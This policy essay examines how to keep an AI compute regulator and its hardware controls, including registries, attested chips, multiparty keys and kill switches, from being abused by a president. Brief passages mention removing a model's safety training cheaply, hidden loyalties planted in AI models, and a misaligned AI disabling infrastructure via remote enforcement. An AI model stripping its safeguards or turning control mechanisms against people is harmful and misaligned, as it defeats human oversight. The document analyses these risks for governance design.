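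Roberts has a serious argument for this result. Officials who don't answer to the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to answer to Congress instead, and voters find it harder to know whom to blame. People who share Jeremy Howard's fear of an unelected board in charge of AI may well agree. However, the argument assumes that voters can still replace the president in a fair election. This assumption is reasonable for a regulator of misleading advertisements, but less reasonable for one that could cut off the opposition's access to AI during a campaign.

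The ruling may also affect staff. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, asked what it meant for civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that the majority had made no exception for civil-service protections. Lawfare points out that the majority didn't decide the matter. Until the Court does, an engineer who reviews cluster licences can't be sure of keeping their job after a disagreement with the White House.

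### What is left for a compute regulator

The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) calls the space left for other independent agencies "a dark and small room". A chip registry might still qualify. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. An office that collected figures on clusters and reported them to Congress would have a fair claim to independence, especially if Congress put it in the legislative branch alongside its own auditors. The office would probably have to rely on the Justice Department to seek fines from late filers, and a president could tell the department not to seek them.

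The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. Congress could create a similar court for compute licences, but the ordinary federal courts are safer because their judges have life tenure.

For the licensing agency itself, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a quorum of commissioners, or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party.

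A supermajority rule for revoking licences can fail if it counts sitting members instead of seats. Suppose a commission has five seats, the president's party may hold at most three, and the president fires both minority members. The remaining three commissioners can't revoke a licence if the law requires four votes, but they can if it requires four-fifths of sitting members and all three agree. The law should therefore base the threshold on the number of seats, and a licence should continue unless the commission votes to end it.

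The drawback of this rule is that a commission without enough members couldn't shut down a dangerous cluster either. It also couldn't license newcomers, unless the law let a company go ahead after passing its audit and waiting a set time. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto any attempt to take power back from these agencies, so Congress would find it much easier to write the limits into the law that creates a compute regulator than to add them afterwards.

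### Central banks, electoral commissions and nuclear regulators

Central banks have kept their independence best. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress can protect the governors of the Federal Reserve from removal. Trump had tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court held that he first had to give her notice and a hearing, and it let her stay in office while she fought the case. The Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the general rule. The exception rests on the history of two early national banks, which a compute regulator can't claim.

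Financial markets also protect central banks, since investors may sell a country's currency or bonds if its leader interferes with the bank. This protection is far from complete, as Erdoğan dismissed three Turkish central-bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021 even though the lira fell.

Britain's approach would be easier to copy in a compute law. The Bank of England sets interest rates, but the Treasury can give it orders in "extreme economic circumstances". An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and even an approved order lapses after three months.

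An electoral commission's independence depends more on who appoints its members than on how hard they are to remove, because a leader who picks sympathetic people has little need to fire them. India's constitution makes its chief election commissioner as hard to remove as a Supreme Court judge. But in 2023 Parliament gave the prime minister and a minister chosen by the prime minister two of the three votes on the panel that selects commissioners.

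The US Federal Election Commission regulates campaign money. It has six seats, at most three for either party, and needs four votes to act. In 2025 it fell below four members after Trump removed a Democrat and two Republicans left, so it could no longer punish anyone. A compute commission would be in roughly the same position after a president emptied its minority seats. Americans can still vote when the commission can't act, because thousands of state and local officials run the elections.

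Nuclear regulators are the closest comparison, since they also grant technical licences to a few large companies while governments press for speed. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when "leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson said the firing was without cause but didn't challenge it, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

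Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that by February 2026, before *Slaughter*, the White House was reviewing all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft rules and had moved some of the commission's authority to the Energy Department. Jud Mathews, a law professor, concludes in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the commission is now under direct presidential control and that nuclear accidents have become more likely. Mathews advises the commission to stand by its statutes, which still require it to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a duty courts can enforce. The risk is that commissioners will do what the president wants without being asked.

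This problem has also occurred in Canada. In late 2007 the country's nuclear regulator kept a reactor shut because safety upgrades were missing, which caused a shortage of medical isotopes. Parliament passed a law within days to restart the reactor. A month later, the government dismissed the regulator's president, Linda Keen. The government had a strong humanitarian argument, and opposition parties voted for the restart. But a regulator that can stop something people urgently need will make enemies, and so would a compute regulator whenever it delayed a popular model.

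### A licence revoked 60 days before an election

Suppose the Pennsylvania company rents AI to several opposition campaigns. Sixty days before a national election, an agency cites a security breach, revokes the company's cluster licence and orders it to shut down the same day. American states must send ballots to soldiers and citizens abroad at least 45 days before a federal election, so some people will be able to vote 15 days after the order.

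| Safeguard | When it could act | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and a chance to fix the problem | Before the revocation, unless officials claim an emergency | 60 |
| Automatic pause while a court decides | Day 0 | 60 |
| Report to opposition legislators | Day 2, if the law sets that deadline | 58 |
| Expiry of an unconfirmed emergency order | Day 14, if the law says so | 46 |
| Court order, at the speed of Lisa Cook's case | Day 15 | 45 |
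| Court order, at the speed of Anthropic's first win | Day 27 | 33 |
| New law overriding the agency | Probably after the election | 0 |
| Inspector general's findings or annual report | Probably after the election | 0 |

Twenty-seven days is fast for a lawsuit, but it is nearly half of the time left in the campaign. Anthropic also failed to get its other designation suspended. If this company also failed to get a suspension, a final ruling in its favour might come months after the vote, too late to restore the weeks the campaign had lost.

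An automatic pause on challenged orders works much better. In Germany, a company that challenges an official order can usually carry on until a court decides. Officials who want the order to take effect immediately must explain in writing why it can't wait, and the court can still suspend the order. An American compute law could include the same rules.

A law could also forbid the government from revoking access to compute close to an election without a judge's permission. Federal law already bars states from systematically removing voters from their rolls in the last 90 days before a federal election. But in October 2024 the Supreme Court let Virginia go ahead with removals that lower courts had blocked under that rule.

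Telling opposition legislators within two days would give the campaigns time to look for another supplier, though it wouldn't keep the chips running. Other licensed companies might be afraid to take the campaigns on. A quick court order would reassure those companies only if they believed they would get a quick order themselves.

If a president ignored the court order, the company could keep its cluster running, and the president would have to send people to stop it or get the power company to cut its electricity.

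### Speed against restraint

This delay could defeat the purpose of regulating compute. For example, a developer could finish a dangerous training run while its lawyers argued about procedure.

In an emergency, the best safeguard is to let officials act first but make their order lapse unless a court confirms it. American surveillance law already works this way. The attorney general can approve an emergency wiretap on a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court doesn't approve the wiretap, it has to stop.

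A compute law could let officials suspend a cluster immediately, require them to file their evidence within three days, and end the suspension after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The government would have to persuade the judge to extend the suspension, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the company has to persuade a judge to stop it. The suspension would therefore end if the judge was undecided or the government's evidence was weak. Under this rule, the 18-day controls on Fable 5 would have ended four days earlier unless a judge had extended them.

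The surveillance court is an imperfect model because it usually hears only the government and has approved the great majority of applications. A compute court should hear the company as well, with lawyers cleared to see secret evidence. Judges may still defer to officials on national security, and Mathews doubts that generalist judges are good at complex safety decisions. Technical advisers would help more with judges' lack of expertise than with their deference.

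A president could get around the time limit by letting the suspension lapse and issuing another on slightly different grounds, much as British ministers can remake their 30-day emergency regulations. To prevent this, the law would have to require a judge's advance approval for any second suspension of the same cluster within, say, six months.

Officials could also suspend only part of a company's operations. The main worry is often a large training run, whereas the campaigns only need the company to keep running models it has already trained. Stopping the run for two weeks would delay a new model without shutting off anyone's chatbot. Pausing training wouldn't help if the danger came from a model already in use, as the government said of Fable 5. Even then, officials might be able to block only one function or a few customers.

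The hardest case is a real danger that officials can't prove in 14 days. If the suspension lapses and they were right, the result could be far worse than an unfair election. A judge could allow one longer extension when the evidence is serious but incomplete. Its length should depend on how likely such a disaster seems, compared with how likely a president is to invent the threat.

A defiant president might keep the cluster suspended after the order lapsed. The company could lawfully switch its chips back on, and anyone sent to stop it would know the order had lapsed. That protection disappears if the president can disable the chips remotely without anyone else's approval.

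## Technical safeguards and the dispersal of compute

A president willing to defy a statute would find it harder to ignore a limit built into hardware. Officials can't look up a company's customers in a registry that never recorded them, and if a chip shuts down only when four people have signed the order, no smaller group can shut it down. Safeguards like these depend less on officials' good faith than statutes do, but most of them exist only as designs or prototypes.

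### Registries that answer few questions

A chip registry needs no new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as highly feasible in under a year. The law could give a small office access to the full records and limit everyone else, including the president's staff, to totals or answers to a fixed list of questions.

However, totals can reveal information about individual companies. Suppose an official asks how many AI chips are in Pennsylvania and is told 240,000. The official then asks for the total excluding companies that serve political campaigns, and is told 140,000. If only one company serves campaigns, the official knows that it has 100,000 chips. Statistical agencies guard against this by fixing the questions in advance, adding small random errors, or withholding totals that cover only a few respondents. This last method works badly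 for compute because so few companies own large clusters.

Companies can even calculate their total number of chips without a central record. Suppose three companies hold 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips. Each splits its number into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 200,000, but no company has seen another's number. However, the method can't catch a company that lies about its own chips. Any two companies that share their numbers can also work out the third's by subtracting theirs from the total.

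These methods suit customer lists better than company totals. If the registry hid each company's total, a newspaper couldn't discover that one firm held 40 percent of the country's chips, and a ministry could hide its own clusters inside the national figure.

### Chips that report only compliance

A registry can't show what the chips are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check this without letting an inspector see the work itself. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that can see everything going in and out. During training, the second processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation it took. The devices could then add up the receipts and report only that a model was trained with fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations. If somebody opened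 the case, the device would erase its signing key.

Receipts can also help an inspector show that something didn't happen, such as a secret training run, without reading users' questions. At the speed Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, the Pennsylvania company's 100,000 chips could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations a month. If receipts show that 90 percent of this capacity was idle or used to answer users' questions, the unexplained 10 percent is 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations a month, and a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 13 months.

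Parts of the design already exist. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can prove to an outsider which software is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) runs language models this way on Nvidia's H200 chips and reports negligible loss of speed. Training is harder to protect because it uses thousands of chips at once. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that trusted execution environments for AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the lack of multi-chip support as the central limitation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

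Users of these systems must also trust the companies that make them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the cloud versions as essentially joint products of chipmakers and cloud operators, and a president could pressure both. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so anyone can look for hidden weaknesses.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries data in or out of an AI data center, without changing the chips. The taps record a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. If an auditor later asks about a particular hour, the company must send that hour's data to a sealed facility, which checks it against the recorded hashes. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a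 small team of engineers for a few months.

None of these designs deals with chips that the government doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests chips that block forbidden work wherever they are, but says that making them tamper-proof poses major technical challenges.

A compliance report does not show what a cluster is being used for. The Pentagon could truthfully report that one of its clusters had trained no oversized model while using it to search the tax records of opposition donors. Privacy is a good safeguard for a company's customers, but auditors of the executive's own clusters need full logs.

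### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that a chip-tracking system is affordable but has significant shortcomings. It recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run its servers. This would avoid conflicts of interest in the industry, but an administration could threaten to withdraw the certification.

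The server's operator has little power if the chip only reports its location. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) takes this approach and lets Commerce require a report when a check fails, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The operator has much more power if a chip stops working when the server doesn't reply. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips use servers run by several governments. They also suggest making the chips' messages anonymous so that an operator can't ignore one company's chips, but they admit that an operator could defeat this by refusing to answer any chip that didn't identify itself.

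### How many people should hold the keys

Multiparty control limits what an official can do alone. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "start switch" that would let very large jobs run only after several parties had signed them with separate cryptographic keys. The cryptography already exists, but AI chips that check for the signatures are still speculative.

If n people hold keys and an action needs t approvals, any n − t + 1 holders can block it, because their refusal leaves only t − 1 others to approve. With five holders, any three can block an action that needs three approvals, and any one can block an action that needs all five. A high threshold therefore makes an action harder to misuse, but it also lets a few holders block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the blocking number as n − k, where k is the threshold, but this is one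 too few.

Now suppose a president puts pressure on all five holders, and each gives in with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the threshold is three, the president succeeds when three, four or five give in:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

So misuse succeeds about 16 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if one person held the only key. The 0.3 is made up, but the pattern across thresholds is useful:

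| Approvals needed | Chance that pressure forces the action through | Refusals needed to block it | Chance that pressure blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 5 | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 4 | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 3 | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 2 | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 1 | 83% |

A president who wants to hurt a rival would abuse a shutdown power by using it, so shutting down a cluster should require approval from most of the holders, such as four of five. The same president would abuse a power over training runs by refusing permission, so starting a run should require fewer approvals. If the Pennsylvania company needed four approvals to start training, pressure on the holders would stop it 47 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if it needed two.

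A low threshold for training lets a reckless developer proceed after finding only two lenient holders. The government's own training runs should need four signatures, because the president would want them approved.

A high threshold for shutdown can also prevent a justified shutdown in a real emergency. If each of five holders independently has a 10 percent chance of being asleep, mistaken or in the company's pay, a justified shutdown fails about 1 percent of the time when three must approve it and about 8 percent of the time when four must.

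These figures assume that each holder decides independently whether to yield. If one person can dismiss all five holders, they may well yield or resist together, in which case misuse succeeds 30 percent of the time whatever the threshold. If the president can dismiss only three, and those three yield or resist together, misuse still succeeds 30 percent of the time with a threshold of three, but only about 15 percent of the time with a threshold of four. The threshold should therefore be higher than the number of holders any one person can dismiss.

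After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the head of any agency that holds a key. Some keys should therefore go to people outside the executive. Federal judges are a natural choice, since they already approve search warrants. Members of Congress probably couldn't hold keys, because the Constitution doesn't let them carry out the laws they pass.

Sastry and colleagues cite the electronic locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for multiparty control. The locks are a poor precedent for restraining a president. They stop officers from using a weapon without authorisation, but an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

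### Why an off-switch reverses the arithmetic

Petrie and colleagues point out that a "stop" signal would be unreliable because the chip's owner could block it. The only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The holders would sign renewals, and the chips would stop if too few holders signed.

For a shutdown to need four of five holders, the law must let any two of them renew the licence. If three refuse, the other two can then keep the cluster running, but one holder alone can't. *International Security Applications* suggests going further and accepting a single signature from any of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

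Vacancies are dangerous under this system. If a president fired four holders and replaced none of them, only one would be left to sign, and the cluster would stop when its licence ran out. Year-long licences would at least give the courts time to act.

The same paper proposes different thresholds for changing the rules and for keeping them. Every holder would have to sign a new rule, but a majority could extend the existing rules for, say, three months. This would stop one holder from threatening to let everyone's chips lapse. But if the extension threshold is too low, a few holders could agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for their own data centres.

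Another safeguard is a baseline that the chips always allow. A small cluster could run anything, and a large one could keep running models that the holders had irrevocably approved. The Pennsylvania company might then lose the ability to train new models but could still serve the opposition's campaigns. But nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous, as officials believed Fable 5 had. The baseline would also be very hard to build, since engineers couldn't reliably fix mistakes in it afterwards.

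### Should remote disabling exist at all?

Nvidia, whose chips would need the mechanism, opposes it. In summer 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues", including a supposed ability to shut its chips down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). In August Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips had any such feature and arguing that they never should.

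Nvidia's main objection is that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure, which it calls a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for officials. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and agrees.

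Nvidia's security argument is sound, although the company had a commercial reason to make it, because Chinese customers wouldn't want chips that the US government could turn off. Sastry and colleagues also warn that attackers, or even a misaligned AI system, could use remote enforcement to disable computing infrastructure. Multiparty control would help against the theft of one key, but not against a flaw in how the chip checks signatures. Nvidia is less convincing when it lists the medical scanners and air-traffic systems that use its products, since most proposals would cover only specialised data-centre chips.

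Remote disabling makes most sense for smuggled chips, because American inspectors can't walk into a data centre in China. Representative Bill Foster originally planned to require that unlicensed chips be unable to start, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Remote disabling might also help in an emergency that leaves no time to send anyone. Sastry and colleagues would consider it only where the expected harm is extremely high.

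The case for remote disabling is much weaker for domestic clusters. Officials can take a court order to a data center in Pennsylvania, and the power company can cut off its electricity. Remote disabling would let the government shut down a cluster without the cooperation of the people who carry out these steps, and their power to refuse is one of the protections against a president who ignores the courts.

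Congress has moved away from Foster's original idea. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the change when it claims that the bill forbids kill switches, because the clause it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring one. CSIS describes a draft that went further and barred features that could disable a chip without due process. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would make officials study further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. The version that FDD Action (2026) endorsed in March kept a study of possible enhancements but said that the required mechanisms must not affect how chips function.

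*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would probably include the Chip Security Act. On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott backed including a group of chip-export bills in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A ban on kill switches would also need to cover software updates. Under the design by Petrie and colleagues, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Whoever signed those updates could add a kill switch later, or disable the chips by refusing to sign the next update.

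### Several suppliers and several jurisdictions

Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems couldn't give a plotter control of the whole army. The suppliers would also have to use different developers' AI to design and run their products. If three robot makers all relied on one developer's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could spread to all three companies' robots.

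Dispersing compute among several suppliers protects better against the head of a company than against a president. The Pentagon was able to blacklist Anthropic partly because it could buy AI elsewhere, and a president can make the same demand of every supplier. A sole supplier would have more bargaining power, but a president who won it over would have no one else to persuade. Having several suppliers is therefore still safer, especially if they also sell to the opposition.

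Forethought does support one kind of remote off-switch, a hard-coded one for autonomous weapons that stays under human control. It also wants orders to large groups of these weapons to need several people's approval. Halting the weapons should require fewer people than ordering an attack. If any two of five keyholders could halt a robot army but four had to approve an attack, a president would struggle to use it in a self-coup. However, a foreign enemy who stole two keys could disarm the country.

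Clusters in different jurisdictions make a complete shutdown harder. An American agency can close a site in Pennsylvania but can't send Canadian police to close one in Quebec. It can still pressure an American company that owns both, so having independent owners matters as much as having sites abroad. Forethought suggests supporting frontier AI development in several countries.

### Compute for legislatures and courts

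Forethought recommends giving trusted bodies outside the executive, including legislators from several parties, the same access to advanced AI as the head of state. This access is much less useful without compute, so a legislature also needs its own chips, or a contract for compute that the executive can't cancel.

A law could give Congress's auditors and the federal courts AI compute worth 1 percent of the executive's own. One percent of the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request would be $295 million. The amount would grow as the executive bought more chips.

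Auditors don't have to repeat all the government's work, and checking 1 percent of it could be enough to detect repeated abuse. Suppose officials abuse 200 licensing or tax decisions, and the auditors' AI examines a random 1 percent of all decisions. The chance that it examines at least one abusive decision is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The sample would usually miss a single abusive decision, but the victim could complain. The auditors would still need complete records and the ability to recognise abuse.

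Courts have a harder job because they must decide every case, not just a random 1 percent. If government lawyers used AI to file ten times as many lawsuits, judges would need enough AI help to read all of them, and defendants would need help to answer them. A law could give courts more compute automatically as the number of government cases rose.

Funding is the main weakness of giving the courts and Congress their own compute. By law, the president must send Congress the budget requests of the courts and the legislature unchanged, but Congress can refuse to fund them. A ruling party with a majority in Congress could cut the auditors' funding or give all the legislature's compute to its own members. The minority would need a share of that compute fixed by law, on machines that the majority's staff couldn't search.

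### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought also recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. It describes a scenario in which the developers of robot soldiers never specified whether the law or the head of state came first. Under this rule, the law would come first. It more tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens within the country.

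Somebody still has to decide what the law means in unclear cases. AI systems could follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, but those people might have secret intentions. They could follow the rulings of a court or committee, but that body might then seize power by issuing an absurd ruling. Or they could interpret the text themselves, but they might be misled by a loophole. Forethought doesn't choose among these options, and mainly recommends testing AI systems on a huge number of difficult cases before anyone relies on them.

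Requiring AI systems to follow the law would provide limited protection against entrenchment, even if they interpreted the law perfectly. AI soldiers under this requirement should have refused to enter South Korea's legislature in December 2024. But AI clerks would probably have carried out Turkey's 2014 law giving the justice minister more control over judges, because parliament had passed it. The requirement is therefore more useful against a self-coup than against executive aggrandizement.

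A government that holds a model's weights may also be able to train it to stop refusing requests. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards, or not building such models at all. It also suggests storing a fingerprint of the approved weights in several places, so that inspectors could detect any change.

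American suppliers face a legal risk too. After the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, a company whose AI refused an order that the Pentagon considered lawful could face the same blacklisting. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting refusals that a court later upheld.

### The cost of spreading AI widely

The main argument against dispersal is that it also helps terrorists, criminals and foreign spies. Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. With five organisations, the yearly risk of at least one leak is about 10 percent, and with twenty it is about 33 percent. A dangerous model is also harder to shut down if it runs in several countries, since one government's refusal could keep it going.

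These figures support giving dangerous AI to a few independent bodies instead of one body or everybody. Going from one organisation to five ends the monopoly, while going from five to twenty adds much more risk of a leak than the first step did, and probably less protection against a coup. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, but not weapons design. It places hacking tools between the two and would give them first to people who defend critical systems.

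Technology might ease the conflict. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting a model so that it runs only on particular sealed devices. A court could then use the model but not copy it, and the developer couldn't take it back. If the seals held, the court's access would add little risk of a leak. Until somebody shows that they hold against a foreign intelligence service, legislators have to accept some risk of theft in return for courts and auditors that can keep up with the executive.

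Open-weight models catch up with secret models on many abilities within a few months. Keeping a model from a court would therefore delay criminals' access to similar abilities only briefly, but the court would remain behind the executive for as long as the restriction lasted.
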